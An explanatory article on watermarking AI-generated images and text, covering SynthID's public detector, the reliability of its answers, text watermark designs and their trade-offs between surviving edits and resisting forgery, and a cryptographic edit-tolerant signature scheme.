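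In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible label from their AI pictures while leaving SynthID in place, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. This makes the invisible mark more important to ordinary viewers, who have to run a check to find it.

### What a public answer gives an attacker

A public watermark detector can serve as what security researchers call an *oracle*, a system that answers questions an attacker could not answer alone. Someone who has altered a marked picture can use it to check whether the mark is gone, instead of guessing, and a forger can check whether a mark copied onto a real photograph will be detected.

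Repeated answers from the detector help an attacker even more, because the attacker can use them to decide which changes to keep and which to drop. Gesny and Giboulot erased modern neural watermarks using only yes-or-no answers, though they did not test SynthID.

Google's limits make such a search slow. Madden and colleagues allowed their attackers about 5,000 attempts per picture, which would take one account 500 days at ten checks a day. A yes-or-no answer also gives attackers less information than a score would. However, the quota applies to each account, and a determined group can have many accounts. The limits also don't prevent the simplest use of an oracle, uploading a picture once to confirm that an alteration has worked.

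Young and colleagues warn about oracle attacks on watermark detectors and say that a company needs further safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before it opens a detector to the public. A company could put two marks in each picture, let the public test one, and keep the detector for the other private. An attacker who had erased or copied the public mark could not then test the private one. Apple planned its second, secret hash for the same reason. If each partner's marks depended on its own key, an attack tuned to one partner's marks should not automatically work on another's.

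Google has published different defences. Gowal and colleagues list training against attacks, marks that depend on the picture, some randomness in the marks, and limits on queries. They think perfect security is impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks by outsiders impractical. They also discuss storing a fingerprint of each generated picture and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint, so that a forger would have to defeat two checks. Young and colleagues recommend something similar, but Gowal and colleagues present it as an option they explored. They mention secret keys mainly for watermarking models that anyone can download. Their paper came out a year before the website opened, when only trusted testers could use the detector, and it describes neither of Microsoft's safeguards for a detector open to everyone.

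Because the encoder and detector are separate, Google can update the detector at any time, but it can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation. If somebody learned to copy today's mark reliably, Google would have to reject the copies while still recognising 180 billion genuine items. Removal is harder to counter than copying, because an improved detector can't read a mark that is no longer there. Engadget reported when the detector opened to the public that people can strip the watermark in some cases, and Google writes in the website's FAQ that no signal is completely robust.

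Gowal and colleagues see a longer-term answer in marks that use cryptographic signatures, which anybody could check without being able to produce them.

### What an answer proves

A SynthID mark can come from an AI edit as well as from AI generation, so Simons (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Google's sample result states that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and adds that the file may have changed since. A real photograph of a flood may get a positive result because a newspaper used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from it. Somebody who wants to discredit the photograph therefore doesn't need to forge a mark, because an ordinary AI edit can add a genuine one.

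The reliability of a positive answer also depends on what share of uploaded files carry a mark. In the harshest SynthID-O test, 99.7% of marked pictures were detected and 0.1% of unmarked ones were wrongly accepted. If the website had the same error rates, about 91% of its positive answers would be right when one upload in 100 carried a mark, but only half would be right when one in 1,000 did. The real share of marked uploads is probably higher, because people mostly check pictures they already suspect. Google describes false alarms as very rare but publishes no rate for the website.

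Two weeks after the opening, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. The denials don't prove that the labels were false alarms, since a person may not know that an editing app used AI. But nobody outside Google can tell from the detector's answer whether an image is a false alarm, was slightly retouched with AI or carries a copied mark.

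A negative answer proves much less, because most generators do not use SynthID. Meta, for instance, has its own watermark for pictures from its Muse Image models and its own checker, which missed Meta's pictures after cropping when Reuters tested it in July 2026. If half of the pictures a newsroom receives are AI-made and 30% of those carry SynthID, then with the error rates above, a "not detected" answer lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to about 41%.

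Google overstates on its help page that a missing watermark means its AI didn't create or edit the image or video. Further down the page, it acknowledges that a mark may no longer be detectable after many alterations. Google is more careful in the website's FAQ, where it explains that if the detector finds no mark in an AI-made file, either the generator doesn't use SynthID or heavy editing has weakened the mark.

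The result can also depend on which tool somebody uses to check. According to the help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, whereas the website also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The website could therefore find a SynthID mark that Gemini misses in a picture of a flooded street made with OpenAI's generator. If somebody had made the picture with an open generator on their own computer, neither would normally find a mark.

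## Text watermarks: how the window size trades survival against forgery

Google's public website checks images, video and audio, but not text. SynthID has a text version, though, and Anthropic uses a variant of it to mark what its Claude models write. A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. The number of earlier words that influence each choice largely determines how well the mark survives editing and how easily someone can learn to forge it.

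### Favouring words with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and "word" below covers both. At each step the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, often about 50,000 entries, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to watermark text through these draws.

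Before choosing each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding $h$ words, known as the *window*, and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and window always give the same split. The software then adds a constant $\delta$ to the scores of the green words. Setting $\delta = 2$ multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7. If "flooded" and "submerged" were equally likely and only "flooded" is green, "flooded" now comes up 88% of the time. But a word with a probability of 99.9% keeps more than 99% even when it is red. This protects the quality of the text, but it leaves almost no mark on passages where the model has little choice of words, such as a memorised quotation.

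The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the green list at every position and counts the green words. For a text of $T$ words, $G$ of them green, and lists that contain a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Unmarked text scores near 0, and a threshold of 4 wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 30,000. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues made half the vocabulary green, marked texts of 200 words contained 159.5 green words on average, compared with the 100 expected in unmarked text. That average gives $z = 8.4$, and 98.4% of the marked texts scored above the threshold.

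SynthID-Text replaces the single push with a series of rounds, each with its own green list. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, write one round as

$$p_i(x) = (1 + g_i(x) - q_i)\,p_{i-1}(x),$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the probability of word $x$ after round $i$, $g_i(x)$ is 1 if the word is green and 0 if it is red, and $q_i$ is the total probability of the green words before the round. Green words gain and red words lose, but averaged over all possible lists, every word keeps its original probability. The detector again counts green words, now over all the rounds. Since the lists still depend on a window, the same trade-off arises.

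### One word or four

A position counts as evidence only if the detector can recreate its green list. That requires the word itself and every word in its window to be unchanged. If each word survives editing with probability $s$, independently of the others, the position keeps its evidence with probability

$$s^{h+1}.$$

For $s = 0.8$ this is 0.64 with a window of one word and 0.33 with a window of four. Positions that lose their evidence are green half the time, as in unmarked text, so the average score shrinks in proportion. A 200-word text that started at 8.4 would drop to about 5.4 with a window of one and still pass. With a window of four it would drop to about 2.8 and fail. The text would then need about 420 words to reach the threshold.

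Real edits tend to cluster, so they damage watermarks with long windows less than this calculation suggests. Someone who rewrites one paragraph in five and leaves the rest alone destroys about a fifth of the evidence, whatever the window size.

A short window is easier for a forger to learn. Without the key, a forger can collect marked text and look for words that follow a given window unusually often. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 one-word windows but about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-word windows. In 24 million words of marked text, each one-word window would appear 480 times on average, while most four-word windows would never appear. But the forger doesn't need them all, because common phrases recur. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) automated this kind of learning and found the watermarks of the time more vulnerable than people had thought.

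Whether removal or forgery matters more depends on what the watermark is for. *TimeMark* (2026), which studies watermarks as court evidence, treats forgery as the greater threat because it creates false evidence, while removal only leaves evidence missing.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proposed a compromise. The key gives each word in the window a number, and only the word with the smallest number helps to determine the list, so an edit elsewhere in the window usually doesn't change the list. If edits replace a fifth of the words with random ones, a position with a window of four keeps its evidence with probability 0.57, compared with 0.33 when all four words help to determine the list. The forger doesn't know which of the four words matters, but has far fewer combinations to learn than if all four did.

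### Several words that each support detection

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, looked for a way to lengthen the window without letting edits erase the watermark. They found that the smallest-number rule survives editing better when there are only a few possible numbers. Several words in the window then often share the smallest one, and any of them is enough to recreate the list. With a 16-word window, using 16 possible numbers instead of as many as there are words in the vocabulary raised detection of text rewritten by ChatGPT from 43% to 73%.

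But 16 numbers allow only 16 green lists, which makes the text less varied. Their method, SEEK, avoids this by splitting the vocabulary into six parts, numbered 1 to 6. Each part has two versions of its own small green list. The software uses one version if any word in the window has the part's number, and the other if none does. Suppose "river" and "street" are both in the window and both have the number 3. Replacing "river" doesn't change the list for part 3, because "street" still selects the same version. Together, the six parts allow 63 green lists instead of six.

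If words are again replaced at random, a position with a window of six keeps its evidence with probability 0.21 if all six words count, 0.56 under the smallest-number rule and 0.70 under SEEK. SEEK therefore does slightly better than a simple window of one word.

Shen and colleagues compared how well SEEK and older watermarks resist removal and forgery. To test removal, they had four automatic rewriters, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, paraphrase three types of marked text. To test forgery, they collected 30,000 marked responses and used a published method that learns from word statistics. The table averages their results. The detectors accepted 1% of unmarked texts as marked in the removal test and 0.1% of ordinary texts in the forgery test.

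| Watermark | Still detected after rewriting | Forged texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 | 55% | 87% |
| Window of 4, all words count | 23% | 23% |
| Window of 3, smallest number | 62% | 99% |
| Window of 4, smallest number | 57% | 90% |
| Window of 6, smallest number | 42% | 18% |
| SEEK, window of 6 | 71% | 12% |

Among the older watermarks, those that withstood forgery lost most of their marks to rewriting, and the others were easy to forge. The smallest-number rule gave little protection at a window of four.

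SEEK's gains depend on the baseline. Shen and colleagues' headline improvement against forgery, 82% to 92%, is measured against the smallest-number rule with a window of four. With a window of six, the older rule already stops most forgeries, and SEEK's main advantage is survival, at 71% against 42%. Against the harshest rewriter, SEEK still lost about half of the marks or more. Shen and colleagues describe the method as breaking the trade-off in the preprint, but say more modestly in the NeurIPS abstract that it expands the boundary.

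The forgery result is also less certain than the survival result. Shen and colleagues tested forgery with the statistical method and with a small model trained on marked text, and SEEK did best against both. But both methods predate SEEK, so the results may not hold against a forger who designs an attack around its structure. Shen and colleagues cite earlier concerns that fewer possible lists make a pattern easier to learn.

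### Choosing among several keys

A company can also make the pattern harder to learn by picking one of several keys at random for each response, so that the text a forger collects mixes several patterns. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this on the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. A forger with 2.2 million words of marked text succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven.

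But more keys made removal easier. Different keys favour different words, so their effects cancel out over many responses to the same prompt. Someone who sends that prompt enough times can estimate what the unmarked model would have written. This method worked 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with over seven. Pang and colleagues found no number of keys that protected well against both removal and forgery, and recommend limiting how many prompts a user can send.

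In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) changed the detector to accept a text as genuine only if *exactly one* key gives a significant score. A genuine response has one mark, but a forger who has learned from responses with different marks tends to reproduce several at once, which the detector reports as a likely forgery.

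Their guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are $n$ keys and a forged text triggers each one with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Exactly one key then responds with probability

$$P = np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The forger does best when $p$ is $1/n$, which makes $P$ equal to $\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$. The main advantage of this bound is that it doesn't depend on how many marked texts the forger has collected. But it is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below about 37% however many keys the company adds. This statistical limit is much weaker than the cryptographic proofs of unforgeability that some other watermarks have.

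In experiments, the defence did better than the bound requires. The table shows how often the detector accepted forged harmful texts for one watermark and one set of harmful requests.

| Keys | Bound | Exactly one key must match | Any key may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 61% |
| 4 | 42% | 21% | 51% |
| 8 | 39% | 12% | 35% |

With four keys, mixing the patterns lowers the forger's success rate from 75% to 51%, and the exactly-one rule lowers it to 21%. When Aremu and colleagues instead trained a model on marked text, the success rate with four keys fell to between 1% and 6%.

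The guarantee assumes that the forger can't sort the collected texts by key. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, a forger who had examples labelled with their keys learned to sort new texts with 92% accuracy, then studied only the largest group and succeeded 65% of the time. Without labels, forgers succeeded up to 62% of the time against a watermark with no window, which uses one fixed green list per key, and up to 45% of the time against one with a window. A short window therefore weakens this defence too.

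Using several keys has modest drawbacks for ordinary users. Each extra key gives unmarked text another chance to match, so the detector must raise its threshold, and with four keys it missed 3% of genuine texts instead of none. Paraphrasing removed the mark about as often as with one key, although Pang and colleagues' removal method exploits the random choice of key. Text pasted together from two genuine responses may also match two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend human review in such cases rather than an accusation of forgery.

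### Keeping the detector private

All of these results assume that the forger can't query the detector. When Pang and colleagues gave attackers a detector that returned its score, the attackers removed the mark in at least 96% of cases and forged it in 85% to 98%, using about three queries or fewer per word. A 200-word text would take up to 600 queries, or 60 days at ten a day. Adding a little noise to the score cut forgery to zero and lowered accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%, but it helped less against removal. The noise was computed from the text and a secret key, so repeated queries returned the same score.

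Companies have been more cautious with text than Google has been with pictures. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that most people can't test for Claude's mark because AI companies keep tight control of detectors and keys. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the window length. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from some older models, such as Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

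Outsiders struggle to confirm that the mark is there. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test for hidden word preferences to Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is marked, and found nothing in ten configurations. In a redesigned test, Fable's word choices shifted with the preceding text, while those of two Claude models then listed as unmarked hardly did. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive by the study's own rules. An unmarked model from another company showed a shift of the same size. After Anthropic began marking the two comparison models, one of them developed a similar shift, which is better evidence that the test had detected the watermark.

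### Small edits that change the meaning

A forger may not need to learn anything about the mark. Suppose a company's chatbot writes a 200-word notice after a flood, including the sentence "The tap water is not safe to drink." A forger deletes "not" and circulates the notice as the chatbot's work. The detector still finds the mark because the chatbot wrote almost every word.

Pang and colleagues call this *piggyback spoofing* and tested it on marked texts from an open model. The forger needs one genuine marked text and doesn't need to know the key. The researchers had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. Of the altered texts, 94% still scored above the threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be both fluent and wrong. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random places. In the median text, the mark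 survived insertions amounting to more than 20% of the text's length.

A more robust watermark can't fix this, as the definition of robustness shows. Pang and colleagues call a mark robust if, for every marked text $x$ and every text $x'$ within $\epsilon$ edits of it,

$$\Pr[\text{score}(x') < \text{threshold}] < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is now a small probability of failure. The condition covers *every* nearby text, whatever it means. A mark that survives the deletion of any one word also survives the deletion of "not". Increasing $\epsilon$ protects the mark against heavier editing and gives the forger more words to change.

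A longer window doesn't help much either. Take a 200-word text with 160 green words, which scores 8.5. Replacing one word affects at most two positions with a window of one, which keeps the score above 8.2, and at most five with a window of four, which keeps it above 7.7. The detector can't locate the change by looking for red words, because 40 of the 200 words were already red. SEEK has the same weakness, since it tolerates edits by design. So does the exactly-one rule, as Aremu and colleagues acknowledge, because the altered notice still carries exactly one key's mark.

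A mark that tolerates some edits and not others could help. Several researchers have tied the green list to the meaning of the text, but *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes that standard models for comparing sentences often miss small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains a model to be sensitive to such changes, including changes of sentiment. If this works, the altered notice loses its mark and looks like any unmarked text. *DualGuard* (2025) criticises such defences for not identifying the tampering, and adds a second watermark to detect and trace it.

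Feng and colleagues also use two marks, with different window lengths. The first depends on a single earlier word and survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so a changed word disrupts it from that point on. The detector reports a text as intact if it finds both marks and as tampered with if it finds only the first. With false alarms on 1% of intact texts, it flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts, while detectors for single-signal watermarks flagged at most 23.1%. The first mark survived paraphrasing about as well as SynthID-Text. The method needed a long window to detect tampering, since a window of 40 characters caught only 7% of altered texts and one of 200 characters caught 88%.

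These tests changed more than a single word, with random edits replacing 5% or 10% of the words and edits that reversed a text's sentiment changing up to 30%. Deleting "not" near the end of the notice would leave most of the fragile mark in place because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, edits to the last few words disturb only the end of it. The fragile mark also doesn't show whether an edit reversed a warning or corrected a spelling mistake. Even an accurate quotation from the middle of the notice would probably count as tampered with, because the detector would lack the preceding text.

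## A digital signature that tolerates edits: the construction of Lin, Shahabi and Song

Statistical defences make forgery rarer but don't rule it out. Switching at random between several keys, for example, still allows a forger to succeed up to 37% of the time. Cryptographers look for a stronger guarantee, that forging a mark would require solving a problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give such a guarantee for a text watermark that still works after some editing. Their paper contains definitions and proofs but no experiments, so it shows what such a mark can achieve in principle and what trade-offs it involves.

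### Accepting only what is close to an original

Lin and colleagues treat a text as a string of bits. If every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 has its own 16-bit number, a 250-word passage is a string of 4,000 bits. They also use a closeness test, $\Phi(\zeta, y)$, which equals 1 if the text $\zeta$ closely matches some part of the answer $y$, and 0 otherwise. Their main test allows up to a fixed share $\delta$ of the bits to differ.

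Their definition then requires that

$$\text{the check accepts } \zeta \iff \text{the attacker has received some answer } y \text{ with } \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1.$$

This combines two requirements. Robustness means that the check accepts every text close to a genuine answer, and unforgeability means that it accepts nothing else. Each may fail only with *negligible* probability, which shrinks faster than every positive power of $1/\lambda$ as the company increases $\lambda$, the security parameter that sets the length of its keys.

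The attacker in this definition can send the chatbot as many prompts as their computing power allows, study the answers and submit texts to the detector. In the public-key version they also have the detector's key. The definition therefore covers the situation Google created when it opened its SynthID detector to everyone.

Older definitions guarantee only *soundness*, meaning that the detector rarely flags text by people who know nothing about the keys and have never seen marked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' false-alarm rate of one in 30,000 is a guarantee of this kind. Soundness is enough for a company that wants to keep its own model's output out of its training data, since wrongly discarding a few human texts does little harm. It doesn't protect against a forger who has collected marked answers. Lin and colleagues add that it doesn't fully protect honest people either, because someone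 who reads a chatbot's answers and then writes in their own words may pick up some of its marked word choices.

### Why an ordinary signature breaks

An ordinary digital signature is unforgeable but not robust, since any change to the signed text invalidates it. By the usual definition, a signature that remained valid for a changed text would be a forgery.

Earlier designs for unforgeable text watermarks accepted that edits could break them. In those by Christ and Gunn and by Fairoze and colleagues, the chatbot writes a passage, signs it, and hides the signature in the word choices of the next passage. To fake a watermarked passage, a forger would have to forge the signature. But correcting one spelling mistake in the signed passage destroys the proof that the chatbot wrote it, even if the hidden signature survives.

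A company could sign a perceptual hash of the content instead of the exact content, because small edits hardly change the hash. But a forger could then attach the company's genuine signature to any other content whose hash matched, and researchers have forged such matches for every widely used perceptual hash they have studied closely.

### A hash that can measure distance

Lin and colleagues instead use a *property-preserving hash*, an idea that Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. It shortens two long inputs so that a procedure can decide from the short versions whether the inputs have some property, such as being close to each other. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin explain in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (2021) how the strongest version differs from ordinary compression methods. Even an attacker who sees the function before choosing the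 two inputs has only a negligible chance of finding a pair that the procedure misjudges.

For example, suppose the original text is the seven bits 1011001 and the check should tolerate one changed bit. The 1s are at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. In binary, these positions are 001, 011, 100 and 111, and adding them column by column without carrying gives 001. The hash consists of these three check bits and an ordinary cryptographic hash of the text.

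Now somebody changes the fifth bit, which gives 1011101. The check bits of the copy are 100. They differ from the stored 001 by 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the change. The software flips that bit back, computes the cryptographic hash of the result, which matches the stored one, and accepts the copy.

If somebody changes the second and sixth bits, the copy is 1111011 and its check bits are 101. The difference from the original's 001 is 100, so the software flips the fourth bit and gets 1110011. This is not the original, so its cryptographic hash doesn't match and the software rejects the copy.

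Lin and colleagues use a similar version for their watermark, adapting a technique that Dodis and colleagues developed for data such as fingerprint scans, which come out slightly different each time. A stronger error-correcting code produces a short list of possible originals near the copy, and the cryptographic hash identifies the right one. To pass off a distant text as a close one, a forger would need a different text with the same cryptographic hash. The software reconstructs the original and compares the two texts directly, so the hash does not have to measure similarity well, as a perceptual hash does. This simpler version is not a full property-preserving hash, because it needs the copy itself as well as the stored hash. It is enough for checking a signature, since the checker always has the copy.

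### Signing the hash

A robust signature takes three steps. The company computes the property-preserving hash $h(y)$ of the text $y$, signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature $\tau$, and publishes both as the robust signature

$$\sigma = (h(y), \tau).$$

Anyone checking a text $\zeta$ against $\sigma$ tests whether the signature $\tau$ is valid for $h(y)$ and uses $h(y)$ to test whether $\zeta$ is close to $y$. An edited text that is still close to $y$ passes because the signature covers the stored hash, which editing the text doesn't change.

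The proof of unforgeability supposes that a forger has a text $\zeta$ and a robust signature that pass the check, although $\zeta$ is far from every text that the company signed with that signature. There are two possibilities:

- *The company never issued this signature.* The forger has then produced a valid ordinary signature without the secret key, which the ordinary signature scheme is supposed to prevent.
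- *The company issued the signature for some other text $y$.* The hash must then have judged $\zeta$ and $y$ to be close when they are far apart. The forger has found a pair of inputs that the property-preserving hash is supposed to make infeasible to find.

Either way, the forger has broken a tool that the construction assumes is secure. In the version based on error-correcting codes, those tools are a collision-resistant cryptographic hash and a standard signature scheme, both of which already protect much of the internet. No widely used perceptual hash has a comparable security argument.

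### Hiding each signature in the next block

A signature is useful only if it stays with the text, and people copy text without its attachments. Lin and colleagues therefore hide the signature in the words, using an existing kind of watermark that can carry a message. The best-developed watermarks of this kind rely on *pseudorandom codes*, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes them as error-correcting codes whose encoded messages nobody with limited computing power can distinguish from random bits.

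Suppose the language model gives the next bit of the text a probability $p$ of being 1, and the next bit of the encoded message is $c$. The software changes the probability to

$$p + \min(p, 1-p) \ \text{ if } c = 1, \qquad p - \min(p, 1-p) \ \text{ if } c = 0.$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the text copies the code. When $p$ is 0.9, the text gets a 1 with certainty if $c = 1$ and with probability 0.8 if $c = 0$. Because the code's bits look like fair coin flips, the average is still 0.9, and nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text. The text then agrees with the code in only 60% of such places, so the code's error correction has to handle these disagreements as well as later edits.

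The code alone may not prevent forgery, even though the best pseudorandom codes reject any string that is far from everything they have encoded. The model's token probabilities make each answer differ from its encoded message, so a text that is far from every answer may still be close to an encoded message. The signature avoids this problem because its check compares texts with other texts, not with encoded messages.

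The chatbot writes its answer in blocks of equal length. The first block carries a random message, and every later block carries the robust signature of the block before it. To check a text, the software takes a stretch two blocks long from every starting position, reads a signature from the second half, and tests it against the first half. It accepts the text if any stretch passes.

In this design, the hiding method provides robustness and doesn't have to prevent forgery, because even a forger who can read and write hidden messages cannot create a robust signature without the company's signing key. With the two-block check, a leak of the key for reading hidden messages would therefore not help a forger, though it could help someone remove the mark.

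### Three texts and what the check does with them

Suppose a company's chatbot writes a 750-word report on a flood, in three blocks, A, B and C. Each block has 250 words of 16 bits each, or 4,000 bits, and the check tolerates changes to 5% of a block, or 200 bits. Replacing a word changes about half of its bits, so an editor can replace about 25 words per block.

An editor makes light changes to the text, replacing 10 words in A and 15 in B. The software can still read A's signature from B because the error-correcting code can fix the 120 or so changed bits. The signature is valid and the edited A differs from the original in only about 80 bits, so the check accepts the text.

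A forger can try to attach a copied signature to an unrelated text by writing 250 words and putting a genuine copy of B after them. The software reads a valid signature from B, but that signature was made for A. The check rejects the text because the forger's words differ from A in about 2,000 bits.

If an editor deletes one word from the middle of B, every bit after it moves forward by 16 places. The first half of B still lines up with the original, but about 1,000 of the 2,000 bits in the second half now disagree, five times the limit. The software can no longer read A's signature from B, and B no longer matches its own signature in C. The check therefore rejects the report, although 749 of its 750 words are intact.

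The deletion would have done no harm if it had been in the middle of A, because the software tries every starting position and would have found B and C together. For the same reason, the forger in the second example would have passed by copying C as well as B. The definition allows this, since the text would then contain 500 genuine words. But a reader who sees only "accepted" might think the forger's opening also came from the company, so a useful check would have to show which part it has verified.

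Lin and colleagues also describe a stricter check, which requires a longer chain of $r$ blocks to pass. The first $r-1$ blocks are then close to consecutive blocks from a single answer, so nobody can piece together verified blocks from different answers. But edits can destroy the mark more easily, because all $r$ blocks must survive.

### Recovering the original

Suppose the flood report contains the sentence "The tap water is not safe to drink", and somebody changes "not" to "now". Only one word has changed, so the text passes, as it would with any mark that tolerates edits. But the software has to reconstruct the original block to check the copy, and it can show the result. A reader who sees both versions will notice the change.

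Lin and colleagues call this *recoverability* and give it the same two-sided guarantee. If a text closely follows two or more consecutive blocks of an answer, the software returns the exact original text of all those blocks except the last. Whatever it returns is a genuine passage from an answer, except with negligible probability. Recovery needs only the checking key and the edited text, not the model, the prompt or a database of past answers. Their example is a teacher who recovers the AI text behind a student's essay to judge whether the student used AI in a permitted way.

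Recoverability answers the weakest point of every edit-tolerant mark, though it leaves the judgement to a person and helps only if that person looks.

It also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. If the key is public, anyone can undo small replacements. If somebody replaces a patient's name in a chatbot's letter with a made-up one and publishes the letter, readers may be able to recover the real name.

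This would be hard to avoid, since Lin and colleagues prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance allows the original to be recovered from its hash and a close copy. One can flip bits of the copy one after another until it is exactly at the limit of what the check accepts. From there, flipping a bit that differs from the original brings the copy closer and the check still accepts it, while flipping a bit that agrees takes it over the limit, so testing each bit in turn reveals every difference.

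### Edits that move the text

The guarantee covers replaced bits but not inserted or deleted ones, which is its main weakness for everyday use. People often add and delete words when they edit text, and paraphrasing tools rewrite whole sentences. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that differences between bit strings may not capture many ways of removing a mark.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, explain why this is hard to fix. The usual pseudorandom codes rely on relationships between bits at particular positions, and one insertion or deletion shifts every later bit. Ordinary codes add a known pattern that helps to realign the text, but a pseudorandom code can't contain a fixed pattern because an observer would notice the same bits in every answer.

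Their method uses a random mapping that turns $k$ insertions or deletions into roughly $k^2$ replacements, which an existing code can correct. It works with ordinary bits and can carry the long messages a signature needs, but the share of edits it tolerates shrinks as the text grows. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) also covers codes that withstand edits. According to Huang and colleagues' comparison, the only earlier code for ordinary bits that tolerates a fixed share of edits needs a secret key and a less standard assumption.

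In research on pseudorandom codes, a public key usually lets anyone write a code, while reading it requires the secret key. A publicly checkable watermark needs the opposite, so Huang and colleagues' public-key codes don't provide one by themselves.

Better codes alone would not be enough, because the signature also has to tolerate insertions and deletions. Lin and colleagues think such a signature is achievable if it only has to accept texts that need few edits to turn into the original and reject those that need very many, with no guarantee for texts in between.

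The check can also fail on a quotation that nobody has edited. In the flood example, a 500-word quotation that starts in the middle of A and ends in the middle of C contains only one complete block, B, and the check needs two. A quotation has to be almost three blocks long before it is certain to contain two complete ones.

### The last block

The software reads C only to find B's signature, so the guarantee doesn't extend to C. A text can pass if its first block is close to a genuine one, even if nothing in the proof connects the second block to the company's answer. Lin and colleagues call this a subtle gap and hope that better ways of hiding messages will narrow it.

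The gap matters more for short answers. The final block is unprotected because no later block carries its signature, and an answer shorter than two blocks, or 500 words in the flood example, cannot be verified. A longer chain reduces the unprotected share of the text that passes, from half with two blocks to a fifth with five, but a five-block chain would need 1,250 surviving words.

### How much editing the signature can survive

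Lin and colleagues give two complete versions of the watermark, which differ mainly in who can read the hidden signatures.

| | Secret reading key | Public reading key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check a text | The company, or a service it runs | Anyone |
| Changes tolerated per block | A fixed share of the bits | A share that shrinks as blocks get longer |
| Especially fragile part | None | The opening of each block, which must stay unchanged |
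| Text required | Highly unpredictable | Some unpredictability in every passage |
| What the hiding method relies on | A problem about noisy equations | An idealised hash function |

Even a fixed share has a limit, because the signature gets longer as the tolerance increases. If the check should tolerate changes to $r$ of the $n$ bits in a block, the hash needs at least

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{r}$$

bits. The reason is recovery. There are $\binom{n}{r}$ texts that differ from a given copy in exactly $r$ places, and the hash has to contain enough information to pick out the right one. For long blocks, this comes to about $nH(\delta)$ bits, where $\delta = r/n$ and $H(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$.

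The next block has to carry all of this and also survive the same share of changes. Information theory limits a code that corrects a share $\delta$ of random errors to $n(1-H(\delta))$ bits of message. The signature fits only if $H(\delta)$ is at most one half, so $\delta$ can be at most 11%. Since replacing a word changes about half of its bits, the construction could never tolerate replacing more than about 22% of the words in every block. The practical limit is lower, because known codes fall short of the theoretical bound and the disagreements between the text and the code use up some of the errors the code can correct.

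The public version is much more fragile. It divides each block into short pieces and has the model regenerate each piece until a public function of its words gives the bit that the piece should carry. Changing one word in a piece makes its bit unreliable. Each piece carries one bit, while a typical cryptographic hash and signature together take about 768. With pieces of 16 words, a block would need more than 12,000 words to carry them, and the check needs two blocks. That is far longer than most chatbot answers, even before adding anything to tolerate edits.

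### Predictable text

The secret-key version is shorter but needs text that is very hard to predict. The kind of pseudorandom code that Lin and colleagues use can correct errors only when they affect less than a quarter of its bits. Under the embedding rule above, a text bit disagrees with the code with probability $\frac12 - \min(p, 1-p)$. The average of this probability is below a quarter only if the less likely value of each bit has an average probability above a quarter, which requires more than half a bit of entropy per bit of text. Entropy measures unpredictability, and a fair coin flip has one bit.

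According to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. If each word is written as 16 bits, that is a sixteenth of a bit of entropy per bit of text, about an eighth of what is needed. A more compact encoding would help, but it would have to be much more compact. Poems and invented names may have more entropy than prose about a flood, and a recited law or a standard form has almost none.

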